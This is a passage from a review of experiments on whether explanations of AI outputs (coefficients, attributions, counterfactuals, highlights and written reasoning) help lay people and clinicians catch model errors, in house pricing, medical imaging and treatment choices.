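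The weight a person gives the model's prediction is the fraction of the gap between their first estimate and the prediction that they close. Someone who first estimates $900,000, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and settles on $1.2 million gives it a weight of 0.5. The weight did not differ significantly between the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature one (t(819) = 1.27, p = 0.205). Labeling the hidden model "Model" or "Human Expert" also made no clear difference to the weight (t(1005) = −0.38, p = 0.704).

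In this experiment, people who saw the coefficients corrected the model's price for the three-bathroom apartment as much as the others did. They had already judged the apartment once with nothing else on the screen, which may have been enough to notice the layout. But the researchers had also cut the practice round from ten apartments to three and put the odd apartments in random order in the first round, so the earlier judgment may not be the only reason.

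A pilot study showed that the timing of predictions matters. Participants gave a first price for each apartment and then saw the model's prediction before moving on to the next. Those who could see the model's two-feature formula soon gave first prices closer to predictions they had not yet seen (t(239) = −3.42, p < 0.001), probably because they had learned to add $350,000 for each bathroom. Recording a judgment before seeing the output is a form of cognitive forcing, but that judgment may no longer be independent when a reviewer uses the same simple model every day.

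The fourth experiment had no guessing step, yet visible coefficients again did harm, so anchoring on one's own guess can't be the only cause. Half of the participants saw a red message on two apartments, pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. One was the 726-square-foot apartment. The other, also made up, had three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the model priced it at $1,140,000. The message moved people further from the model's price on both apartments (t(791) = −4.72 and t(795) = −5.00, both p < 0.001), and when it was shown, visible coefficients no longer made a significant difference on either.

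This fits the overload account but does not prove it. The message also asked participants to consider the layout when predicting, so besides directing their attention, it may have served as a hint to depart from the model. The formula may also have persuaded people who did notice the layout, since it gave them a reason for the high price, namely three bathrooms at $350,000 each.

The message also appeared only where the model was badly wrong, so the experiment shows that a warning can increase corrections, but not how often it would lead people to make a good estimate worse. A lender that flagged every home with an unusual layout would flag some that its AVM had priced correctly.

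Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list several limits of their experiments. They tested one kind of model, in one domain, with lay people. Participants may have found bathrooms and floor area a strange pair of features, and they may have thought the two-feature model crude because they could see six features it did not use. The eight-feature model lowered the price for each additional room to offset the overlap with bedrooms and bathrooms, which could have looked like a mistake. The flat fee of $1 to $2.50 is a further limit, because participants earned nothing extra for pricing carefully.

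The researchers do not conclude that developers should keep models secret. The visible coefficients let them work out where the model would fail and design the three-bathroom apartment, which is the use of explanations that Fok and Weld leave to developers and auditors. For reviewers, they suggest flagging unusual cases, asking for the reviewer's own judgment before showing the model's prediction, and hiding the model's internals until the reviewer wants to see them.

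### Evidence without a recommendation

Another approach is to withhold the model's answer and show only the evidence. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) tested this with 302 people from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia, who judged whether 12 homes in Ames, Iowa, belonged in a low, medium or high price range. The researchers chose the homes so that the model was wrong about six of them, with high confidence in three cases and low confidence in the other three. This let them measure directly how often people went along with wrong outputs.

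One group saw the price range the model recommended and the evidence for and against it, such as how strongly the home's age and location counted either way. A second group saw the same kind of evidence but not which range it referred to. The third group saw the evidence for and against each of the three ranges and had to choose among them.

| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right | Brier score |
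|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% | 0.29 |
| Evidence only | 54.2% | 41.3% | 0.30 |
| Evidence for and against each range | 53.3% | 24.4% | 0.27 |

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than hesitant ones, and a lower score is better. The third group scored significantly better than the first (p = 0.016) and the second (p = 0.003). All three groups took about 18 minutes.

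Part of the drop in agreement with wrong outputs is automatic, because people can't copy an answer they haven't seen. Comparing the two groups that saw no recommendation is more informative. Both agreed with about the same share of wrong outputs, but people who could compare the three ranges rejected far fewer correct ones.

Whether a lender should withhold the recommendation depends on how accurate its model is. The third group's rate of agreement with wrong outputs was 20.6 percentage points lower than the first group's, and its rate of rejecting right ones was 6.6 points higher. If those rates held for other models, withholding the recommendation would produce more right answers only if the model was wrong on more than about 24% of homes. The threshold would be higher if some people who rejected a wrong range chose another wrong one, such as rejecting "medium" and choosing "low" when the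 answer is "high". The model in the experiment was wrong 50% of the time, so the method looks much better there than it would with a good model.

A further 95 people did the same task and explained their choices in writing. Those who saw a recommendation often compared it with the features of the house. One rejected it because the house was very old and the model did not seem to account for this. People who saw evidence for each range used it more than the other groups did on 10 of the 12 homes, and they noticed when two ranges had similar support.

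The method failed on one home where all the evidence favored "medium" and some counted strongly against "high". Every participant chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". The evidence came from the same model that made the error, so it convincingly supported the wrong answer. Comparing the ranges can show users when the model is uncertain, but it doesn't help them detect a confident mistake.

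### Highlights and ranges

Other recent experiments have mostly tested whether an explanation makes people's prices more accurate on average. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) had 421 people in the United States each price 12 Ames homes alone and then revise their prices with a model's help. Participants earned a bonus for accuracy. The researchers disguised two of the six features, the year of remodeling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and rescaled their values. One model used all six features, and the other used only the four participants could understand. Added noise kept the six-feature model from being more accurate, so both models had an average error of about 14%.

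Some participants saw feature attributions from SHAP, a common method that averages the effect of each input over different combinations of the others. For one house, the lack of a fireplace had an attribution of −$13,300. Other participants saw the same attributions, with highlights on the features where the model added the most to what people already knew. To choose these features, the researchers collected price estimates from a separate group, estimated how much the model's prediction could improve on them, and divided that improvement among the features.

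With the better-informed model, the prediction alone reduced people's average error by 5.96 percentage points. Adding plain attributions did not improve on this (5.88 points), but the version with highlights reduced error by 6.94 points. With the other model, the version with highlights reduced error by 5.31 points, less than that model's average of 5.96 across all three formats. Highlights seem to help only if the model has information that people lack. Guo and colleagues call the study a proof of concept because they created the gap in people's knowledge themselves. They did not report results separately for bad predictions, so the study does not show whether highlights helped people catch the model's mistakes.

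Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested two forms of counterfactual explanation. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on artificial data modeled on the Dutch housing market. The 236 participants saw either no explanation, SHAP scores, a single counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. In an invented example, a participant shown a single counterfactual might read that the estimate would be €50,000 lower if the house had 12 square meters less living space. An interval counterfactual would give a range, such as 10 to 16 square meters less.

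The experiment had three parts, each with its own measure:

- **Average error.** Participants priced 20 houses with the model's prediction and explanation in view. Those with interval counterfactuals made smaller errors than those with no explanation (p < 0.05). SHAP scores (p = 0.163) and single counterfactuals (p = 0.079) had no significant effect.
- **Understanding.** Participants saw 20 more houses without the prediction and guessed both the sale price and what the model would say. No group did significantly better than another on either.
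- **Trust.** For each of 30 houses, participants chose whether the model or they themselves would set the price. Those with interval counterfactuals chose the model more often than those with no explanation (p < 0.01). In half of the trials, the researchers hid three of the ten features, and there the difference disappeared.

The paper describes interval counterfactuals as superior, which overstates its results. Interval counterfactuals did better than no explanation, but the three types of explanation did not differ significantly. The failure to improve people's guesses of the model's output contrasts with the New York experiments, where a formula with two coefficients helped a great deal. A random forest with ten inputs has no short rule for people to learn, and one counterfactual per house describes very little of the model.

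The third part does not show whether participants trusted the model at the right times. They generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves, so choosing the model more often was usually sensible. But Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, which they note would be necessary to distinguish warranted from unwarranted trust.

### Comparable sales, adjusted step by step

Appraisers justify a price with comparable sales, and Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Comparables XAI*, turned this practice into an explanation. Their software starts from the actual price of a similar home and changes one feature at a time until the features match the home in question. At each step, it uses the model to work out how much the price should change. A fixed rate per square foot would miss the fact that extra space may be worth more in a small house than in a large one. One of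 the paper's examples runs as follows:

| Step | Change in price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the comparable home | – | $600,000 |
| Reduce living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet | −$76,800 | $523,200 |
| Raise condition from 3 to 4 | +$2,800 | $525,900 |
| Move from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown | +$44,800 | $570,700 |

A second comparable, priced at $710,000, came to $662,300 after adjustment. The software weighted the two comparables by their similarity to the home, at 46% and 54%, which gave $620,200. Small discrepancies are due to rounding.

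This format gives a reviewer more to check than most. The last step adds nearly $45,000 for a move of about 260 feet, and someone who knows the area could reasonably object. The screen also showed the model's own prediction for the home, which was only $504,600, and its record on similar homes, which a list of weights does not contain. The model had underpriced both comparables, by 7.6% and 11.3%, so a reviewer could suspect that its prediction for this home was also too low.

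Zhang and colleagues tested the format with 330 people, who estimated either house prices near Seattle or software developers' salaries. One group saw the step-by-step adjustments. The others saw the comparables alone, with a regression fitted to them, or with a one-step adjustment. Each person gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the true value, and the researchers took its midpoint as the person's estimate.

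The step-by-step group had the smallest errors (p < 0.0001) and gave narrower ranges (p = 0.0008), while the other three formats were about equally good. A second comparable reduced errors (p < 0.0001), but a fourth increased them again (p = 0.0014). The researchers did not compare cases in which the model was right with cases in which it was badly wrong, so the experiment does not show whether people would catch a wrong valuation. Narrower ranges are an improvement when the model is right, but when it is badly wrong they could mean that people have become more confident in a mistake.

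In an earlier session, 25 students thought aloud as they worked, and their comments suggest how people might use the format. One student saw that the model had underpriced every comparable, so they raised the estimate. Another found the errors unhelpful when the model had overpriced some comparables and underpriced others. A third checked only that each adjustment went in a sensible direction, then accepted the combined price. A fourth became convinced after a few practice cases and stopped opening the detailed steps, which is how automation bias might begin.

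The researchers also interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of experience. All were willing to try such a tool, and one said they would not trust a prediction without an explanation. They liked seeing one feature change at a time because this matched their work. One treated a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable was not similar enough, a check that requires no knowledge of the model. The interviews collected opinions about the format and did not test whether the professionals could use it to find a wrong valuation.

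They disagreed about the intermediate steps. One welcomed them as extra reference points for homes with few good comparables. Another objected that the steps have no real market price and that building further adjustments on them could add uncertainty. In the example above, an appraiser can look up the $600,000 sale, but the 910-square-foot version at $523,200 exists only in the model.

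## Experiments in which clinicians see a model's output with an explanation

The people who priced apartments in the New York experiments had little basis for judging a price. Clinicians know far more about illness than those participants knew about Manhattan property, so a clinician who sees a strange explanation might realize that the output is wrong too. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI explainable so that clinicians can review it, according to the University of Michigan news release *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith).

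### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) that included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. All the patients had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could no longer keep the gases in the blood at safe levels. For each patient, the clinician judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was a cause.

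The first two of the nine vignettes included no model and served as a baseline. The next six included a model's ratings of the three diagnoses. Three of these used a standard model, and three used models that the researchers had trained to be biased. One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see an explanation, which consisted of colored highlights on the parts of the X-ray that had most influenced the rating. The other 231 saw only the ratings. In the last vignette, the advice came from an imaginary colleague.

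At baseline, the clinicians were right about 73.0% of the diagnoses. The table shows how the models changed this.

| What the clinician saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with highlights | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with highlights | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

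The highlights recovered 2.3 points of the loss from the biased models, but the confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the difference could be due to chance. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit, but even a 7.2-point gain would leave clinicians about four points worse off than with no model.

The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, reported that most of the loss was in specificity, the share of patients without a condition whom the clinician correctly judges not to have it. One would expect this if clinicians followed a model that predicts pneumonia in everyone over 80.

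A real model may be sound for most patients and biased for a few. Suppose clinicians' accuracy rises by 4.4 percentage points on the 90% of patients for whom the model is sound and falls by 9.1 points on the other 10%. Average accuracy then rises by about three points (0.9 × 4.4 − 0.1 × 9.1), and anyone looking only at the average would miss the loss in the smaller group. The average would fall below the baseline only if the model were biased for more than about a third of patients.

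### Why clinicians missed the clue in the highlights

When the age-based model rated pneumonia as likely, the explanation highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age and unrelated to pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had considered these explanations obvious. They expected participants to notice that the model was going wrong and stop relying on it, and were surprised when they did not.

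The clue is less obvious to a clinician. The ribs overlap the lungs on a flat chest X-ray, so a colored patch on bone can look like a patch on the lung behind it. A clinician who recognizes the bone still has to know that the color marks influence on the rating, not disease, work out that thin bone is a stand-in for age, and conclude that the rating is little evidence about this patient's lungs. Jabbour similarly said in the university's release that clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate.

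Highlights can also mislead when they fall in a sensible place. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that highlights the lower left of a mole. A dermatologist who finds a suspicious feature there will assume that the program used it. But the same area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, and the program may have learned that doctors tend to measure and mark the moles that worry them. The highlight shows the location but not the reason, so doctors have to supply the reason themselves, which Chanda and colleagues call the interpretability gap. Doctors are likely to assume that the program's reason was the one they would have had.

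In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), some neurosurgeons struggled to interpret color maps meant to explain a model's output on brain scans. One wondered whether a colored area marked dead tissue inside the tumor, then saw a larger area of dead tissue with no color and gave up, calling the map "just confusing". Another wanted to know why areas outside the tumor were colored. The researchers had compared 16 ways of producing such maps and picked the one that most accurately reflected the model's computation, so an inaccurate map is unlikely to be the main cause of the confusion.

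The neurosurgeons also rated how well each map matched their own judgment, from 0 to 10, and the average was 6.1. Among four examples in the paper, the map for one correct prediction scored 3.1 and the map for an incorrect one scored 6.7. A doctor who used the look of the map to decide whether to trust the prediction would have rejected the correct one and accepted the incorrect one. However, Jin and colleagues chose these examples to show the range, and they question whether the recorded diagnosis in the second case is right, so the two scores illustrate how such errors could happen but don't measure how often they do.

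### Separating the advice from the explanation

Comparing doctors working alone with doctors who see both a prediction and an explanation doesn't show which of the two caused any difference. Chanda et al. and Jin et al. therefore added the prediction and the explanation one at a time.

| Accuracy | Melanoma or harmless mole | Grade of brain tumor |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 66.2% | 82.5% |
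| With the model's prediction | 72.3% | 87.7% |
| With the prediction and its explanation | 73.2% | 88.5% |
| Model alone | 81% | 88.0% |

In both experiments, nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. The explanation added less than one percentage point in each, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34 for melanoma and p = 0.35 for brain tumors).

The melanoma result is the more surprising of the two, because Chanda and colleagues designed their system to close the interpretability gap. The system looks for features that dermatologists themselves use, such as thick branching lines or black dots near the edge, and classifies a mole as melanoma if it finds at least two. Its explanation names the features and outlines them on the image, so the 116 clinicians who saw it could check each claim against the image, which they could not do with highlights alone.

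When clinicians also saw an explanation, their confidence in their own diagnoses was about 12% higher than with the prediction alone, and their trust in the system's decisions was about 18% higher. They also agreed with the system slightly more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1% (p = 0.009). When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. That increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.126), but there is no sign that naming the features helped clinicians catch mistakes. The system also marked uncertain predictions, and clinicians trusted these just as much as the confident ones (6.96 and 6.95 out of 10). Every clinician saw the predictions before the explanations, so practice may have contributed to the changes.

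In the brain-tumor experiment, 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, looked at 25 MRI scans and decided whether each tumor was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower-grade glioma. For each scan, they recorded their own answer, answered again after seeing the model's prediction, and answered a third time after seeing the highlights. Jin and colleagues published the counts at each stage, so readers can separate the cases the model got right from those it got wrong.

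| Stage | Doctor wrong when the model was wrong (89 decisions) | Doctor wrong when the model was right (670 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Own answer | 39 | 94 |
| After the prediction | 47 | 58 |
| After the highlights | 46 | 54 |

Seeing the model's prediction led doctors to correct 36 of their errors and to abandon eight right answers. The highlights changed only 13 of the 759 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse, and made almost no difference when the model was wrong.

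This design may understate what the highlights can do. By the third answer, the doctors had already committed to an answer twice, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that people may be reluctant to change their minds again. Many doctors also had little interest in the explanation. Asked before each explanation whether they needed it, about two thirds said yes for fewer than three scans in ten. They were more likely to want it when they disagreed with the model, which is when it could have helped most.

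In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of a model's output on medical images. Highlights and other attributions tended to improve clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was unclear. In several studies, clinicians made better decisions when explanations showed similar past cases or named medical concepts. However, Chanda and colleagues' explanations also named medical concepts and did not improve accuracy.

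Ud Din and colleagues call this evidence "methodologically fragile". They treat any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias, since a few individuals can decide its result. They rejected 90 papers at the last stage of their search because no health professional had helped evaluate the explanations.

### When a language model writes out its reasoning

The strongest evidence in favor of explanations comes from radiologists who read a written argument. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases from a picture quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case had a few lines about the patient and one or two scans, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis rather than choosing from a list. One group worked without help. The other three saw output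 from GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that was already well behind the best available when the experiment ran in late 2025. Of these three, one group got a plain answer, another got a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and the last got step-by-step reasoning that ended in a single diagnosis.

Compared with no help, the chain of reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points (p = 0.001). The plain answer raised it by 5.0 points and the list by 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant. Accuracy was 7.2 points higher with the chain of reasoning than with the plain answer (p = 0.040). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that written reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors.

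Their figures for right and wrong advice support a narrower conclusion. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the model. Where it has two figures, the first is for cases where the model's explanation was correct and the second is for cases where it was incorrect.

| Format | Model's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 75% | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
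| Ranked list (first diagnosis) | 65% | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Chain of reasoning | 80% | 90.8%, 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who read the reasoning did far better than the group with the list, but they followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a plain answer with almost no explanation.

Radiologists who saw GPT-4's reasoning did 7.2 points better than those who saw only its answers, but much of that advantage probably came from GPT-4 giving better answers. It got one more case in 20 right when asked to reason step by step. Since radiologists followed correct advice about nine times in ten, that one case could account for up to about 4.5 points. The rest may reflect a greater willingness to accept correct answers. Radiologists who saw the reasoning accepted 94.0% of the correct diagnoses that came with a faulty explanation, slightly more than when the explanation was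 sound. If they had been using the explanation to check the diagnosis, its flaws should have made them more hesitant.

Spitzer and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether the model's accuracy explained the result. The reasoning still had an advantage over the plain answer in a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). But in the subset of cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the plain answer, and the reasoning had no significant effect. They note that this second analysis excludes the cases in which the format could have mattered most.

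The list did poorly even though doctors learn to compare several possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete and discourage people from thinking of a sixth. That would explain why radiologists chose something from the list, but not why they so often chose the first item. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. In the Ames housing experiment, people who saw evidence for each price range followed fewer wrong outputs, but the system did not show which range it favored. A ranked list shows which diagnosis the system favors, so it may work as a recommendation with extra text.

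All of these comparisons rest on few errors, so a single persuasive mistake could shift the percentages considerably. The model was wrong in five cases with the plain answer, seven with the list and four with the reasoning, and these cases were not all the same.

### Choosing a drug or a dose

A biopsy or the later course of the illness can usually confirm whether a doctor read a scan correctly. Treatment decisions are often impossible to confirm this way, because nobody finds out what would have happened with a different drug. An explanation might be more useful for treatment decisions, because the doctor has to weigh reasons as well as get a fact right.

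*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in which 220 US clinicians, nearly 90% of them in psychiatry, chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician judged 17 scenarios, five of them without advice. The other 12 showed a top recommendation and four alternatives, with the predicted chance that the patient would stay on each drug for at least three months and the risk of dropout. The researchers made up this output so that the top recommendation was right eight times and wrong four times. They described each recommendation as coming from a different model so that clinicians would not form a view of one model's reliability.

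Five specialists in psychiatric drugs had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667. Right advice raised the clinicians' score to 0.384, an increase that could be due to chance, while wrong advice lowered it to 0.299 (p = 0.0018). The clinicians were as confident with wrong advice as without any.

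The advice came with one of four forms of explanation, including a placebo that said only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes.

| Explanation | Score with right advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that contributed to the prediction | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Rules of thumb from experts, such as giving a sedating drug to a patient with insomnia | 0.390 | 0.327 |

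Clinicians given wrong advice scored lowest (0.262) when it came with facts from the patient's history, and only this format left them significantly below their score without advice (p = 0.004). This result is the basis for the warning in the paper's abstract about explanations that are easy to interpret but contain limited information. The evidence for that warning is weak, because 0.262 was not significantly lower than the 0.298 for wrong advice with no explanation. Wrong advice may do about the same harm in every format, and none of the explanations clearly protected clinicians from it.

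Under-reliance was at least as large a problem. Clinicians could have scored 1 by following the advice whenever it was right, but they mostly chose something else. Those who described themselves as extremely familiar with machine learning took the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who were not at all familiar with it. The more familiar group also scored lower and felt more confident. Part of the gap between clinicians' scores and the ideal may reflect legitimate disagreement, since several antidepressants are often reasonable and the standard was the view of five people. The researchers also reused five patients under different names, and clinicians who recognized them may have repeated an earlier choice.

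In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied how doctors set insulin doses, which they do several times a day for some patients. Eight hospital doctors in China set doses for 40 past patients, first alone, then with a model's recommended dose, and finally with the recommended dose and a list of the ten factors that had most influenced it. At least a week separated the stages. A panel of three specialists supplied the reference doses.

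| What the doctor saw | Average distance from the panel's dose | Confidence, from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's records only | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| Records and the model's dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| Records, dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Only the last row showed significantly higher accuracy than the first (p < 0.01). Adding an explanation to the dose did not significantly change accuracy. As in the imaging studies, confidence rose at every stage, but the explanation's contribution is uncertain.

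He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations in ten cases so that each factor appeared with another factor's effect, and had experts confirm that none of the resulting statements made medical sense. The recommended doses still came from the model, and the doctors did not know that anything was wrong. The benefit of the explanations shrank and sometimes turned into harm, especially for the less experienced doctors.

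This suggests that the doctors read the explanations and that the content affected them, but it is harder to say whether they were misled. He and colleagues measured benefit with a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who noticed that the explanation was nonsense and became less sure of the dose would have responded sensibly, yet could have lowered the score. For this result, the paper does not report accuracy and confidence separately, and four doctors in each experience group are too few to settle the question.

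The rules that He and colleagues used to produce their genuine explanations raise a different concern, because they may have hidden faults in the dosing model. An early version of the explanations sometimes listed effects that contradicted medical knowledge. In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin had fallen from six units to three and the blood sugar after lunch had risen, but the explanation listed this combination as a reason to give less insulin. The researchers added rules that prevented such statements, and the share of items that experts judged fully correct rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The rules changed the software that writes the explanations but not the dosing model. They fixed the problem if the explanation had misdescribed the model, but if the model really did treat the pattern that way, they removed the only sign of trouble that a doctor could have seen.

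### What vignettes leave out

Vignettes have an advantage over hospital records because the researcher knows the right answer and can assign explanations at random, as in the housing experiments. The researcher can also show doctors dangerous advice without putting patients at risk. Jabbour and colleagues could not ethically have given doctors on a ward a model that diagnoses pneumonia based on age. Few methods are better than a randomized vignette experiment for testing whether one screen leads to better judgments than another.

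The online study of neurosurgeons is a poor guide to how often doctors would catch errors in practice. It could underestimate the rate because the neurosurgeons had only the scans, without even the patient's symptoms. A doctor at the bedside can listen to the patient's chest, order another test or ask a colleague, and so may know facts that the model lacks. The study could also overestimate the rate, because participants had no other patients to care for at the time and knew that somebody was examining their decisions.

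The experiments also contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate. Half of the model ratings in Jabbour and colleagues' study came from biased models, and a third of the antidepressant recommendations were wrong. People who see an error only once in 50 cases may stop looking for errors, but they would also see many more cases from the same model. Clinicians had little chance to notice a pattern from three biased ratings in an online survey. If they had worked with the age-based model for months, they might have begun to wonder why so many older patients seemed to have pneumonia.

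Jin and colleagues compare the testing of medical AI with the four phases of a drug trial. The model is tested first alone, then with clinicians on simulated cases, then in randomized trials in real clinics, and finally through monitoring after release. All the experiments with clinicians described here belong to the second phase. Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai had been using the insulin system since December 2022, but the study by He and colleagues still belongs to this phase because they measured the effect of the system's explanations using past patients' records, not the doses that doctors gave on the wards.

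## Whether domain knowledge helps people catch errors

Clinicians in the vignette experiments often followed wrong advice, much as lay people did when pricing apartments. But the two groups did different tasks, so knowledge of the subject may still help. A fairer test would give the same wrong advice to people who know more about the subject and people who know less.

Domain knowledge could help a reviewer in three ways. The reviewer may be able to reach an independent answer, as when a radiologist reads a scan and sees no tumor where the program reports one. They may recognize a bad explanation as implausible, as when a house price turns out to depend heavily on the street number. They may also know facts missing from the model's data, such as that the walls are damp. People can have one of these advantages without the others. For example, a homeowner who knows about the damp may have no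 idea what the house is worth, and an appraiser who works from the same records as the model can estimate a price but won't know about the damp.

### An independent answer

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assign each a BI-RADS category, a standard grade for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. The radiologists were told that an AI system had suggested the categories they were shown, but the researchers had chosen these themselves. All ten suggestions in the training set were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a news release from RSNA, the society behind the journal that published the study.

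| Experience | Radiologists | Chose the right category when the suggestion was right | Chose the right category when it was wrong | Error rate above which their review would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 51% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 43% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28% |

The last column gives the threshold f/(f + h), based on each group's rates of correcting wrong suggestions (h) and spoiling right ones (f).

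Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists chose the right category more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, the group that did so least often, but even the very experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. The pretend system erred in 30% of the test cases, so at these rates very experienced radiologists would be right about one percentage point more often than the system, and inexperienced ones about eight points less often. Dratsch said in the release that his team had expected wrong suggestions to sway the less experienced readers but was surprised that they also affected the highly experienced ones.

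It is less clear how much of this damage the suggestions caused. The trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging reported that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI, so nobody knows how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have graded correctly on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, adds that systems in clinical use are wrong far less often than the suggestions in this study, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

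*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) provides the missing no-AI baseline, but for a different task. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are weak bulges in an artery wall, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI falsely flagged a harmless feature, such as an artery that splits in two and rejoins. The table shows how often readers correctly rated those scans as unremarkable.

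| Experience | Without AI | With the false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 19 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Moderately experienced | 18 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Very experienced | 19 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

Without AI, the inexperienced readers were right as often as the very experienced ones. They did worse only when the false alarm contradicted them, which suggests that experience helped readers keep a correct answer more than it helped them reach one. Each group had just three readers, though, so one unusually firm or hesitant reader could explain much of the difference.

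Specialists using AI can also get cases wrong that they would have gotten right alone. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers found) was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. Still, a missing prompt may be harder to overrule than a false one, because it gives the reader nothing to examine and reject.

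### Radiologists and other doctors

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, compared 138 radiologists with 127 doctors trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each doctor diagnosed eight patients from an X-ray and a short description, along with advice that was wrong in two of the cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

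| Result on the two cases with wrong advice | Radiologists | Other doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Both diagnoses right | 28.3% | 17.3% |
| One right | 44.2% | 41.0% |
| Neither right | 27.5% | 41.7% |

These shares imply that when the advice was wrong, radiologists still reached the right diagnosis in about 50% of cases and the other doctors in about 38%. That is a modest advantage for people who read such images professionally.

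The radiologists were better at recognizing bad advice than at resisting it. They rated the quality of wrong advice one point lower than that of correct advice, compared with a 0.4-point difference among the other doctors. They also gave lower ratings to advice labeled as coming from AI, but the label made no significant difference to their diagnoses. If a hospital asked its radiologists about a system, they would sound skeptical, and the hospital might wrongly conclude that they were checking the system closely.

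Wrong advice did the most harm when the problem was in a part of the X-ray that readers are known to overlook, such as behind the heart or at the very top of the lungs. A doctor who knows about these blind spots can look there before accepting the advice. General experience may matter less. More experienced radiologists made more accurate diagnoses overall, but none of the traits Gaube and colleagues measured, including years of experience, significantly predicted which doctors would misdiagnose both cases with wrong advice.

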